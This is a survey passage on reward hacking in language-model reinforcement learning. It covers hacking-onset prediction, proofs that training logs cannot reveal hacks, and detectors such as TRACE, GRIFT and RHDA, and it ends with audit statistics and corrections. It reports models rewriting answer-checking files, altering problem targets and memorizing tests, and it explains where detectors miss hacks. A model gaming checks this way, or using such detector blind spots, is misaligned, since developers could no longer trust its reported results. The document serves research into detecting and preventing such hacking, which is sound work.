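Even when every run of a recipe ends in hacking, the timing can vary widely. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 GRPO runs with two small Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems, covering 33 settings and more than 19 million responses. Most runs used a loophole that let the model write the function that tested its code. The researchers define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack.

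A higher hacking rate before training did not always mean an earlier onset. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of responses per problem, and it tended to come earlier with more responses. It also varied between runs that used exactly the same recipe.

To measure this variation, Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each on the 4-billion-parameter model. They repeatedly split each set of ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The average error was 23.5%. A 20% difference in onset between two recipes with five runs each could therefore easily be due to chance.

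Their simulator, SimHack, predicts onset without running the recipe. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else, starting from responses sampled before training. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. It selects the problems that the recipe schedules for that step.
2. It draws the planned number of outcomes for each problem from the stored probabilities.
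3. It computes advantages from the rewards of those outcomes, as GRPO does.
4. It adjusts the log odds of correct and hacked responses on all problems, including those outside the batch.

The last step uses numbers that describe how strongly an outcome on one problem affects the others, and SimHack learns them from earlier runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a distribution of onsets. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the eight recipes on the larger one:

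| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The ten small runs cost about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model cost about 49.

This is a strong result, but 11.3% probably understates the simulator's error. The real medians are noisy, so even a perfect prediction would miss them by about 17% if the two halves vary independently and roughly normally. One of the eight recipes also had an error of exactly zero under both methods, presumably because its runs seldom reached onset and Deng and colleagues set onset to the final step for runs that never reached it.

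Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to pick four problem orders. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average for these than for four simpler orders.

SimHack counts only the hacks that its detector recognizes. In a smaller set of runs, the prompt included some example tests, and a program counted as a hack only if it passed all of them and failed every hidden test. A program that stored the example answers and returned 0 otherwise would go undetected if even one hidden test had the answer 0. In the main runs, the detector also flagged failed attempts and correct solutions that came with a rigged test function. Onset is therefore different from the point at which the hacked share reaches one half. A late predicted onset also gives no evidence about kinds of hack that the detector doesn't recognize.

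### What rival explanations predict

The table compares five explanations for a change during training. "Correctness" means the result of a check independent of the training verifier, and pass@k uses the same check with a large k. Several explanations can apply to the same run, and the predictions are tendencies that individual runs may not follow.

| Explanation | Reward | Correctness | Pass@k | Agreement across seeds |
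|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Rises | Lags behind reward, and falls in the strict case | Often falls as hacks replace correct responses | High if the hack is easy to find, but onset varies |
| Noise | Moves either way | Moves either way, and less with more problems and samples | Moves either way | Low, with changes in both directions |
| Verifier rejections | Stays below correctness, but can rise as the model learns accepted formats | Steady or rising | Steady or rising | High, because the same answers fail each time |
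| Memorization | Rises on familiar problems | Rises on old benchmarks but not on new problems | Changes little on new problems | High on the same leaked problems with true rewards, lower with random ones |
| Sharpening without hacking | Rises | Rises with one sample per problem | Flat or falling | High with true rewards, low with random ones |

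## Detecting hacking from the training record and the model's internals

Developers need an independent check of correctness to tell hacking from noise, but they often have none or can run one on only a few responses. They do have the training record, which consists of the prompts, the responses, the verifier's labels and anything they can compute from the model, including its probabilities and gradients.

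### Why the record alone can't reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record can't, in general, show whether a run contains hacks. In an experiment that illustrates this, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying it was a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that deliberately included such hacks. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

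If the developer had wanted only the last two digits, every accepted response would have been correct, but training would have produced the same responses, rewards and final model.

Proposition 4.1 makes this general. It compares two "correctness assignments", which are complete lists of which responses count as correct. Both fit the verifier's labels, but under the first every accepted response is correct, and under the second some are hacks. The proof runs as follows:

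1. Both runs start from the same model and use the same prompts, verifier and random draws.
2. If the two records agree up to some step, both runs sample the same response next.
3. The verifier gives that response the same reward in both runs, because its rule doesn't depend on which assignment is true.
4. The update depends only on the record, so the two models stay identical, and by induction the records agree at every step.
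5. A monitor that reads only the record therefore reaches the same verdict in both runs, and in one of them the verdict is wrong.

Averaged over the random draws, the monitor's detection rate when the hacks exist equals its false-alarm rate when they don't. A monitor that flags 90% of runs with hacks would also flag 90% of the matching runs without them. More logging doesn't help, because the result holds even for a monitor that sees every parameter and gradient and can make any number of extra queries to the same verifier.

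Even a developer who knows that some accepted responses are hacks can't tell from the training record which ones they are. For Proposition 4.2, Moya and colleagues take an assignment that labels some accepted responses correct and others hacks, then swap all of those labels. Both versions contain hacks and produce the same record, so any label the monitor gives an accepted response is right under one version and wrong under the other. The monitor's error probabilities under the two versions therefore add up to 1, and at least one is 50% or more.

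The same swap shows that no repair based only on the record is guaranteed to work. Suppose a controller uses the record to adjust each update so that hacks become rarer and correct responses do not. If the two groups were swapped, the same update would have to make the originally correct responses rarer but not the original hacks. No update can do both, so no such controller works under every assignment of hacks and correct responses that fits the labels (Proposition 4.3). The result also applies to penalties that keep the model near a reference policy, since they resist a fall in hacks as well as a rise.

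### What a detector has to add

The proof treats prompts and responses as strings whose meaning the monitor can't use. Anyone who reads the digit task can see that it asks for every digit, which rules out the assignment under which the last two digits are enough. Moya and colleagues therefore claim only that no monitor can succeed under every assignment that fits the labels. They allow that a monitor can succeed on a particular task if it has knowledge that rules out the misleading assignments.

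Practical detectors rely on an assumption about what hacks look like. If a detector does well on planted hacks, that shows the assumption fits those hacks, but it is weaker evidence that the detector will catch other kinds.

### Alarms from training curves

The detection methods that need the least computation monitor training for sudden changes in average reward, KL divergence from the starting model, or entropy. They work only if hacking changes these quantities faster than legitimate learning does, or in a different direction. The SRT run is consistent with this, since its reward and KL divergence jumped at about the time it collapsed.

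Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on mathematics problems with and without a loophole. KL loss and reasoning length changed in similar ways in both cases, so neither measure distinguished the hacking models from the clean ones.

How quickly reward rises depends on how hard the hack is to find. In the same study, the loophole was a prompt that contained the right answer. When the prompt stated the answer directly, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. When the prompt instead gave a short calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, reward took longer to rise with each added step of arithmetic but reached about the same level. An alarm tuned to sudden jumps could miss the slower runs.

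Some hacks spread even more slowly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for a rigid response format, which took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses.

Honest learning can also cause jumps, for example when a model discovers the answer format that the parser expects. Entropy is no more reliable as a warning, because answer entropy also falls when a model learns the right answer, and the collapsed SRT model had very high token entropy. These studies compare curves but don't set an alarm threshold or count false alarms. To count them, a developer would need several runs of the same recipe without hacking, because curves also differ between seeds.

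### Measuring reasoning effort

Another approach is to have a language model read the chain of thought for signs of cheating. Those signs are scarce when the written reasoning looks sound but the answer came from a loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues call this implicit reward hacking. They base their detection method, TRACE, on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. If so, a hacking model should be able to earn the reward long before its reasoning ends.

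TRACE cuts the chain of thought at several points and makes the model answer immediately at each one. For mathematics, it samples five answers per cut and averages their rewards. It then plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning kept and uses the area under the curve as the score.

Suppose the cuts fall at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that copies a hint might have average rewards of 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.98. A model that works out its answer might have 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for a score of 0.28. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average score of the model before reinforcement learning.

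The researchers planted two loopholes in mathematics and two in code:

- The prompt gave the right answer, disguised as a problem number.
- The verifier accepted any negative number.
- The prompt contained a working program, with an instruction not to use it.
- The verifier accepted any program containing the word "else".

The researchers counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward only because of the loophole. To test this, they replaced the hint with a wrong one or scored the response with a sound verifier.

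In their first test, the hacks came from models trained with a loophole and the honest responses from models trained without one, so a detector could have done well just by telling the models apart. The tests on a single model are more convincing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with F1 as the measure of accuracy:

| Loophole during training | TRACE | Monitor reading the reasoning |
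|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, answer in every prompt | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Mathematics, loophole in 25% or 50% of the data | Above 0.8 | Lower |
| Code, program in every prompt | 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that the detector flags). It doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which matters more as hacks become rarer. With 100 hacks and 100 honest responses, a detector that catches 80 of the hacks and wrongly flags 20 of the honest responses has an F1 of 0.8. If a developer applies the same detector to 10,000 accepted responses, of which 1% are hacks (about the highest share found with the better mathematical checkers), it catches 80 of the 100 hacks and wrongly flags 1,980 honest responses. Only about one flagged response in 26 is then a hack.

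F1 can also make a detector look better than it is when hacks are common. If half of the responses are hacks, flagging every response gives an F1 of 0.67, so TRACE's F1 of 0.6 on code is hard to judge without knowing what share of the responses were hacks.

The assumption about effort can fail. A model may know an answer early because the problem is easy or because it saw the problem in pretraining, and TRACE can wrongly flag this as a hack. The researchers warn that the same kind of error could occur if training teaches the model to keep reasoning after it has settled on an answer. They suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and adjusting the threshold. They also found that models relied less on their written reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is possible.

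TRACE can also miss wrong answers that take as much reasoning as right ones. Most of the faulty programs in Zhang's study of incomplete unit tests looked like ordinary mistakes, so TRACE would probably miss them. It can miss hacks if the starting model already exploits the loophole, because this raises the threshold. It also can't score a response without reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to skip the reasoning when the word "else" was enough, so the researchers left that model out of that test.

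Wang, Joshi and colleagues also propose using TRACE to discover unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them, and the model identified the planted problem number. Their prompt weakens this evidence because it described the pattern in advance, stating that hacking cases "typically have hints at the beginning of questions/prompts".

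### Gradient fingerprints

TRACE judges a response by what the model can answer early. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look instead at how the model's parameters would have to change to make the response more likely. Their method, GRIFT, assumes that hacks and honest solutions call for systematically different changes, even when the text looks alike. It works in four steps:

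1. It selects the five layers that change the model's internal representation most, and attaches a small set of extra parameters (LoRA adapters) to each.
2. For each response, it computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to those extra parameters.
3. It compresses the gradient with a fixed random matrix and scales the result to length 1. This is the response's fingerprint.
4. It sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and an annotator inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks.

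The score for a response is

S = e^(−d_h) / (e^(−d_h) + e^(−d_n))

where d_h and d_n are the squared distances from its fingerprint to the centres of the hacking and non-hacking clusters. A response with d_h = 0.5 and d_n = 1.0 scores 0.62.

GRIFT escapes Proposition 4.2 because of the inspection step. Clustering alone does not show which cluster contains the hacks, the same ambiguity that Moya and colleagues create by swapping labels. The 32 inspected responses are a small audit. Language models served as annotators in the experiments, and a similar monitor did poorly on code when it judged responses one by one. Deciding which of two groups looks more suspicious is easier, which may be why the labelling still worked.

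Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on the disguised answer in mathematics, on a similar hint in code, and on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. On AR-LSAT, a response counted as a hack if its answer was right but GPT-5 judged that its reasoning didn't support that answer. GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8 on both code and AR-LSAT, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. The monitor scored 0.1 on code and 0.4 on AR-LSAT. In mathematics, GRIFT detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when TRACE scored at most 0.53.

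They also used the detectors to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses, removed those that a detector flagged, and fine-tuned on the rest. "True accuracy" here is the share of test responses that remain correct when the hint is wrong:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No loophole at any point | 48.4 | 36.5 |
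| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| Checkpoint where fine-tuning began | 30.5 | 19.6 |
| Fine-tuned on random accepted responses | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 |
| Fine-tuned on responses chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 |

On code, only GRIFT improved on the starting checkpoint. In mathematics, its lead over TRACE is small enough that seed variation could explain it, but the data they selected also differed in quality. Of the responses GRIFT kept, 88% passed the test with a wrong hint, compared with 71% for TRACE, so about one in eight of GRIFT's was still a hack.

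GRIFT always produces two clusters, even when a run contains only one kind of behaviour. When more than 90% of responses were hacks, its F1 dropped because the clustering tends to form groups of more equal size. In a run with no hacking, if the largest difference among responses were the topic or the solution method, GRIFT would split them along that line, and an annotator expecting hacks might mark one cluster as suspicious. The detection tests mostly use checkpoints where hacking is present but not yet dominant, so their F1 scores don't measure how often clean runs would produce such false alarms.

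The tests also provide little evidence about verifiers that accept wrong answers, because a model that copies a hint or guesses the right choice on AR-LSAT still gives the right answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also tested TRACE on the negative-number and "else" loopholes, which are closer to a faulty verifier rule.

### Reading the log of a run with a known onset

To test whether a detector can tell when hacking began, researchers need a training run in which they already know the starting point. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL for this purpose. It uses rubric-based rewards, in which a language model judges each response against written criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues that documents hacking of such rewards caused by faulty judgements and by the design of the rubrics.

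CHERRL gives each response two scores. One judge applies the rubric, and a second judge looks only for a planted feature, such as a particular word or a sentence of self-praise. The training reward is

training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The researchers, unlike the model, could see the two parts separately. They dated the onset to the first step at which both the average gap between the training reward and the rubric score and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference, and reported the full range as an interval. In the run that rewarded a rigid format, the interval spans 142 steps, so the onset of a gradual hack depends partly on how it is defined.

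One study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two data sets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and planted four features in each. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It tended to start later when the feature was rarer among good responses than among poor ones early in training, which fits the idea that learning from good responses can spread a hack.

The detector, RHDA, is a language model agent that reads the log of a finished run. It sees the step number, prompt, response, rubric and total score, but not the two parts of the score. It can open any step, count phrases and run its own analysis code. In successful cases, it compared early and late responses, guessed what the shortcut was, and narrowed down the range of steps over which it became common.

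Wang, Hao and colleagues compared it with a fixed monitor that judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. These are the estimated onsets, using Qwen3.5-plus for all detectors:

| Planted feature and data set | Reference onset (interval) | RHDA | Fixed monitor | Fixed monitor with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, HealthBench | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed | Missed |
| Wording, HealthBench | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed | Missed |
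| Wording, VerInstruct | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 | 190 |
| Format, VerInstruct | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 | 263 |
| Self-praise, HealthBench | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed | Missed |
| Self-praise, VerInstruct | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 | 290 |

RHDA detected all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. Showing the score to the fixed monitor didn't help, which suggests that RHDA's advantage comes from comparing different stages of training. Claude Code, a general coding agent given the same logs, also found hacking in all six runs with each of four underlying models, but it dated the onsets less accurately. RHDA's specialized procedure seems to matter more for dating hacking than for detecting it.

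All six test runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. CHERRL produced two runs without hacking that could have served as controls, but the researchers didn't run the detectors on them. One version of Claude Code dated the HealthBench self-praise hack to step 158, about 300 steps early, because it mistook longer responses for hacking. The same mistake could cause a false alarm in a run without hacking.

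A second version of RHDA, with a different underlying model, dated the same hack to within one step but wrongly described it as a format template. A developer who relied on that description might fix the wrong part of the reward. The agent also sees the whole run, including the late steps where the shortcut is obvious, so its accuracy doesn't show how early it would flag a hack during training.

RHDA depends on a hack leaving a recurring pattern in the responses that a reader who knows the task will recognize as a shortcut. The features planted in CHERRL are recurring patterns by design. Some hacks of rule-based rewards also leave recurring patterns, such as listing the label of every train or rewriting the file that checks the answer. RHDA might find these, but neither it nor CHERRL has been tested on rule-based rewards in this work. The wrong programs that passed MBPP's original tests would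 be harder to find, because a log of such a run would contain only varied programs that pass.

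## Detecting hacking with fresh checks of correctness

An audit can find hacks that can't be found in the training record if it doesn't repeat the verifier's mistakes. For example, the earlier program that returns a list's last element instead of its largest number would still pass a hundred more tests with ascending lists.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are unit tests that the model never sees and that never affect its reward. They catch programs fitted to the visible tests, such as one that stores the expected outputs. If the task is to find the largest number in a list, a hidden test with a list whose largest number isn't last catches a program that returns the last element. But a program that starts its running maximum at 0 fails only when every number is negative, so it passes both sets of tests if neither includes such a list.

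*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the difference between pass rates on visible and hidden tests. Its 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test checks all three together in one query.

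Finished coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on fresh tests. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and fresh tests, which suggests that part of the gap reflects trouble making features work together. Programs that fail for this reason still count as accepted errors, but they don't show that a model set out to exploit the tests.

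Even good hidden tests accept a copied solution. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues hacks in software repair, including cases where agents search for the published fix to a benchmark problem. The fix is correct, so accepting it is an error only if the developer wants the model to work it out unaided.

### A stricter second verifier

A second verifier rechecks the same responses under different rules. It might require an exact answer where the first allowed a tolerance, or run many more tests. If both verifiers use the same answer key, they both accept any wrong answers in it. If both check only the final answer, neither detects bad reasoning.

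The arithmetic task that Khalifa and colleagues built shows that two checks can share a weakness. In nearly all of its hacks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the file that checked the answer, so running the original checking file would expose them. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct instead changed the target number in the problem file. The original checking file would read the altered target and accept the answer, so only a check against the original problem catches both hacks.

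A verifier with more tests isn't always stricter. Zhang reports that the original and extended MBPP test sets share no tests on 313 of 378 tasks. A program can therefore pass about a hundred extended tests but fail one of the three original ones. A developer who wants the stricter standard should require programs to pass both sets.

### Altered versions of a task

Another way to audit a response is to change the task so that a shortcut fails but an honest solution still works, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains. In the list example, shuffling a list can't change its largest number. A program that returns the last element will usually give different answers before and after the shuffle, which exposes it even if nobody knows the right answer. But a program that returns the smallest number passes the shuffling test, so this test can't replace the original tests.

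*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines a shortcut as a response that stops passing once the researchers remove a hint or loophole, similar to how Wang, Joshi and colleagues defined a hack in their tests of TRACE. When the hint is in the prompt, removing it means the model has to answer again, and the new answer may fail by chance. A model that honestly solves a problem 70% of the time will fail 30% of its new attempts, so several attempts with and without the hint are better evidence than one of each.

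This approach finds only the shortcuts that the altered task breaks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants a hack, such as a hidden solution file, and flags every run that opens it, so hacks don't have to be recognized afterward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks. An exact rule identifies the planted hacks but misses all others, so the measured rate is a lower bound. The rate also reflects how readily a model takes a planted shortcut and doesn't measure how many faults the original verifier has.

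### Human and formal-proof audits

A human auditor can notice errors that nobody anticipated, including invalid steps that lead to a right answer. But auditors may share the verifier's mistakes if they rely on the same answer key or misread the task in the same way.

Zhang's audit of programs that passed MBPP's original tests but failed the extended ones shows that it can be hard to judge whether a program is wrong. In a first blind check of 24 programs, 8 verdicts depended on quirks of the tests. In a second check, new evidence overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules for excusing a failure and applied them to all 2,821 programs. As a human reviewer approved more excuses, the share judged truly wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then 48%. Each revision could only lower the figure, so the final one is a conservative estimate unless some of the excuses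 were too generous.

The result also depends on how an audit weights tasks. Zhang's 48% is the share of all suspect programs that were wrong, whereas the average share per task is 81%. The pooled figure measures how much of the suspect reward went to wrong code, but a few tasks with many excused programs can lower it.

Formal proofs remove some of this judgement. A proof checker such as Lean automatically verifies every step of a proof written in its language. It catches invalid steps in mathematics, and a proof about a program covers inputs that no test includes. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches what the developer meant. If the specification for the list task requires only that no element is larger than the result, a program that returns the largest number plus one satisfies it. Translating a model's informal derivation into a formal proof can also repair a flaw in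 it, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the model's response was valid.

### Testing for a rise between rounds

Suppose a developer audits 200 accepted responses from round 1 and 200 from round 4, and finds 10 errors in the first set and 26 in the second. These figures are invented. The estimated hacked share rises from 0.05 to 0.13, and the share over both rounds is 36/400 = 0.09. The usual test for two proportions gives

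z = (0.13 − 0.05) / √(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.08 / 0.0286 ≈ 2.8

If the true hacked share hadn't changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would have a probability of about 0.0052. This is strong evidence of a change if the developer planned only this comparison.

If the developer made ten such comparisons, one per checkpoint, the Bonferroni correction would require p to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, which this result just misses. The hacked share may still have risen, since the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 2 to 14 points. With 300 responses per round and the same error rates, z would be 3.4 and p about 0.0006.

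Hacking in the strict sense requires correctness to fall as well as the hacked share to rise. If the verifier accepted half of the responses in round 1, accepted correct responses made up 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the total. With a hacked share of 0.13 in round 4, that percentage falls only if the verifier accepts less than 0.475/0.87, or about 55%, of responses. Total correctness also includes correct answers that the verifier rejected, so the developer should audit some rejected responses too.

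### Selecting the responses

The calculation assumes the developer chose the audited responses at random from all accepted ones. Auditing the most suspicious responses finds more hacks per hour but overstates the hacked share unless the analysis corrects for the uneven sampling. In another invented example, a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 accepted responses. An auditor finds 40 hacks among 100 flagged responses and 2 among 100 unflagged ones. The raw hacked share is 42/200, or 21%. Weighting each group by its size gives (0.40 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000)/10,000 = 5.8%.

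Several responses to one prompt also carry less information than the same number from different prompts, because a model often repeats its mistakes. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model. The correlation between verifier errors within a group was ρ = 0.53. For m responses per prompt, the effective sample size is

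m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

Xin counted verifier errors of every kind, so the figure for accepted errors may differ. The correlation may also come partly from differences in prompt difficulty, but it reduces the information by the same amount whatever its cause. If each set of 200 responses in the worked audit came from 25 prompts and had this correlation, it would count as about 42 independent responses. If the two rounds also used different prompts, z would fall to 1.3 and p would rise to about 0.20.

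Zhang's errors also clustered by task. The audit covered 2,821 programs, but the 95% interval for the 48% figure is about as wide as 66 independent programs would give.

The simplest remedy is to audit one randomly chosen accepted response per prompt and use the same prompts in both rounds. This also keeps a changing mix of easy and hard prompts from looking like a growing preference for hacks. The audit leaves out prompts with accepted responses in only one round, so the developer should examine those separately.

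### Auditor error

An auditor's mistakes, like a detector's false alarms, matter most when hacks are rare. Suppose an auditor wrongly fails 5% of correct responses and misses 10% of hacks. If the true hacked share is 1%, the audit's estimate will average 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5.9%.

Constant error rates do less harm to a comparison between rounds. With the same auditor, true shares of 5% and 13% would appear as 9.3% and 16.1%, so the rise would shrink from 8 points to 6.8. Error rates that change between rounds can create a false rise, for example if the model's later style is harder to read or the auditor expects to find hacking late in training. Mixing the two sets of responses and hiding the round numbers prevents the auditor's expectations from biasing the comparison.

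Having two people label some of the same responses shows how often they agree, but both can be wrong. In Xin's study, two annotators agreed on all 200 of the responses they both labelled. Xin warns that such agreement is unusual for a task with ambiguous cases and recommends repeating the labelling on a larger scale.

### From one run to a training recipe

Responses from one run describe only that run, however many are audited. Suppose a developer trains a recipe with five seeds, and the hacked share changes by +8, +3, +11, −1 and +6 points, an average rise of 5.4. Pooling 1,000 audited responses per round across the runs, with the overall share rising from 5% to 10.4%, gives a z of about 4.5. Treating each run as one observation gives a 95% interval from −0.3 to 11.1 points. The pooled test shows that hacks became more common across these five runs, but the second calculation does not establish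 that the recipe tends to produce a rise, because its interval includes zero.

Zhang likewise treats the seed as the unit of analysis. With five pairs of runs, an exact test based on the signs of the differences can't give a one-sided p-value below 1/32, or 0.031, even if all five differences have the same sign.

### Correcting training with audit results

Moya and colleagues use audits both to measure hacking and to change the training updates. Their impossibility results show that the training record is missing information about correctness, and audits supply that information.

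Let g again be the gradient of acceptance, which reward training follows, and let h be the gradient of p_H, the probability of hacks. The obvious correction is to subtract some of h, but this can also slow the growth of acceptance or make correct responses rarer. "Projected audit correction" therefore removes the part of h that points along g:

h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g

It then updates the model in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction. Because h⊥ is perpendicular to g, subtracting it leaves the current growth rate of acceptance unchanged. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the acceptance rate is the rate of correct responses plus the rate of hacks, so slowing the growth of hacks speeds up the growth of correct responses by the same amount.

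An invented case with two parameters shows the effect. Let g = (1, 0), h = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1, so h⊥ = (0, 0.8). The rates of change are:

| Update | Acceptance | Hacks | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, g | +1.00 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Raw correction, g − h | +0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |
| Projected correction, g − h⊥ | +1.00 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

Theorem 5.1 states that hacks become rarer and correct responses more common when λ‖h⊥‖² exceeds g·h. Here the two sides are 0.64 and 0.60, so the correction is barely strong enough. The theorem also bounds the hacked share over time:

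q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on how fast the verifier's reward raises the log odds of hacks over correct responses. κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is, relative to the hacked share. The starting share matters less over time, but if the reward keeps favouring hacks, the bound settles at D/4λκ instead of zero.

The theorem assumes that the audits include every hack the policy has any chance of producing during the period, so a new kind of hack that appears halfway through would violate the assumption. Random auditing is a practical substitute. If each accepted response has a known, positive chance of being audited, dividing each discovered hack's contribution by that chance gives an unbiased estimate of h. With a one-in-four chance, for example, each discovered hack counts four times. However, individual updates become noisier as audits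 become rarer, and some may promote hacks.

### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit task described earlier. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1 or 2, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair, so the answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two, so a random string of twelve 1s and 2s would pass one time in four but be fully correct one time in 4,096.

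They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds with each of five seeds. Each round used two prompts with eight responses each. These are the averages on unseen prompts, in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds for correctness:

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Acceptance | Correct | Hacks |
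|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | None | 99.4 | 2.2 ± 2.4 | 97.2 |
| Projected correction | All | 98.9 | 97.2 ± 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Projected correction | Half | 99.1 | 93.9 ± 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 95.2 ± 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Raw correction | All | 99.7 | 98.4 ± 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Raw correction | A quarter | 99.5 | 96.1 ± 1.1 | 3.4 |

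Correctness rose in every corrected run and fell in every run with GRPO alone, so the audits clearly helped. The evidence that the projection helps is weaker. At round 5, correctness was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% with the raw correction, but the raw correction ended slightly ahead. The differences between full and partial auditing are too small, given the variation between seeds, to show how much partial auditing reduces accuracy.

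The conditions were favourable because a program supplied perfect audit labels and because hacks were common enough from the start that even a few audits found many of them. Moya and colleagues also don't compare the correction with GRPO rewarded directly by the audit labels, which is the simpler alternative when a developer can audit every accepted response.

### Cost and rare hacks

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, because each run sampled only 320 responses. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run sampled about 5.3 million. If the verifier accepted half of them, checking a quarter of those would take more than 660,000 audits. Only an automated auditor could do that many, and its errors would then affect training.

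Measuring hacking takes far fewer audits than correcting it, but the total can still be large. Auditing 200 responses at each of ten checkpoints for five seeds means 10,000 audits, or about 830 hours at five minutes each. Starting with only the first and last checkpoints cuts this to 2,000 audits, and the developer can audit the other checkpoints if the hacked share has changed.

Small random audits often miss rare hacks. If 0.1% of accepted responses are hacks, an audit of 200 has an 18% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires auditing about 3,000. If an audit of 200 responses finds no hacks, the true share could still be as high as about 1.5%. Developers can improve the odds by auditing more heavily where a hack would matter most, such as on hard prompts where only one response in a group passed. They can then weight the results as in the detector example.

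### When the second check becomes a training target

Developers who find that a second check is better than the first may want to train on it. This removes the errors that only the first verifier accepted, but the model can still learn errors that both accept, and the second check can't reveal them. The near-zero gap in Helff and colleagues' run with the renaming verifier shows that the model didn't learn to list train names, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that still works after renaming.

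Using a verifier with a different design does not protect against hacking if the new verifier is also too lenient. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training on tasks where exact rules determine both the right decision and the right reasons for it, so the researchers could measure how much a faulty verifier reduced true reward. One lenient verifier reduced it in every replication run, and the model exploited a second, structurally different one even more.

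Projected audit correction makes the audit a training target too. It lowers the probability of hacks that the auditor recognizes while preserving the growth of acceptance. The probability therefore moves to other accepted responses, which can include hacks that the auditor mistakes for correct answers. The digit task had no such hacks because its labels were exact, but a language model auditor would probably miss some. A developer who uses audits in training therefore needs another check, with different weaknesses, to measure the result.

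Choosing checkpoints by their hidden-test scores is a milder form of the same problem. The model receives no reward from the tests, but the developer keeps whichever version happens to do best on them, even if it does so by exploiting their gaps. Tests used for neither training nor selection give a fairer final measurement.
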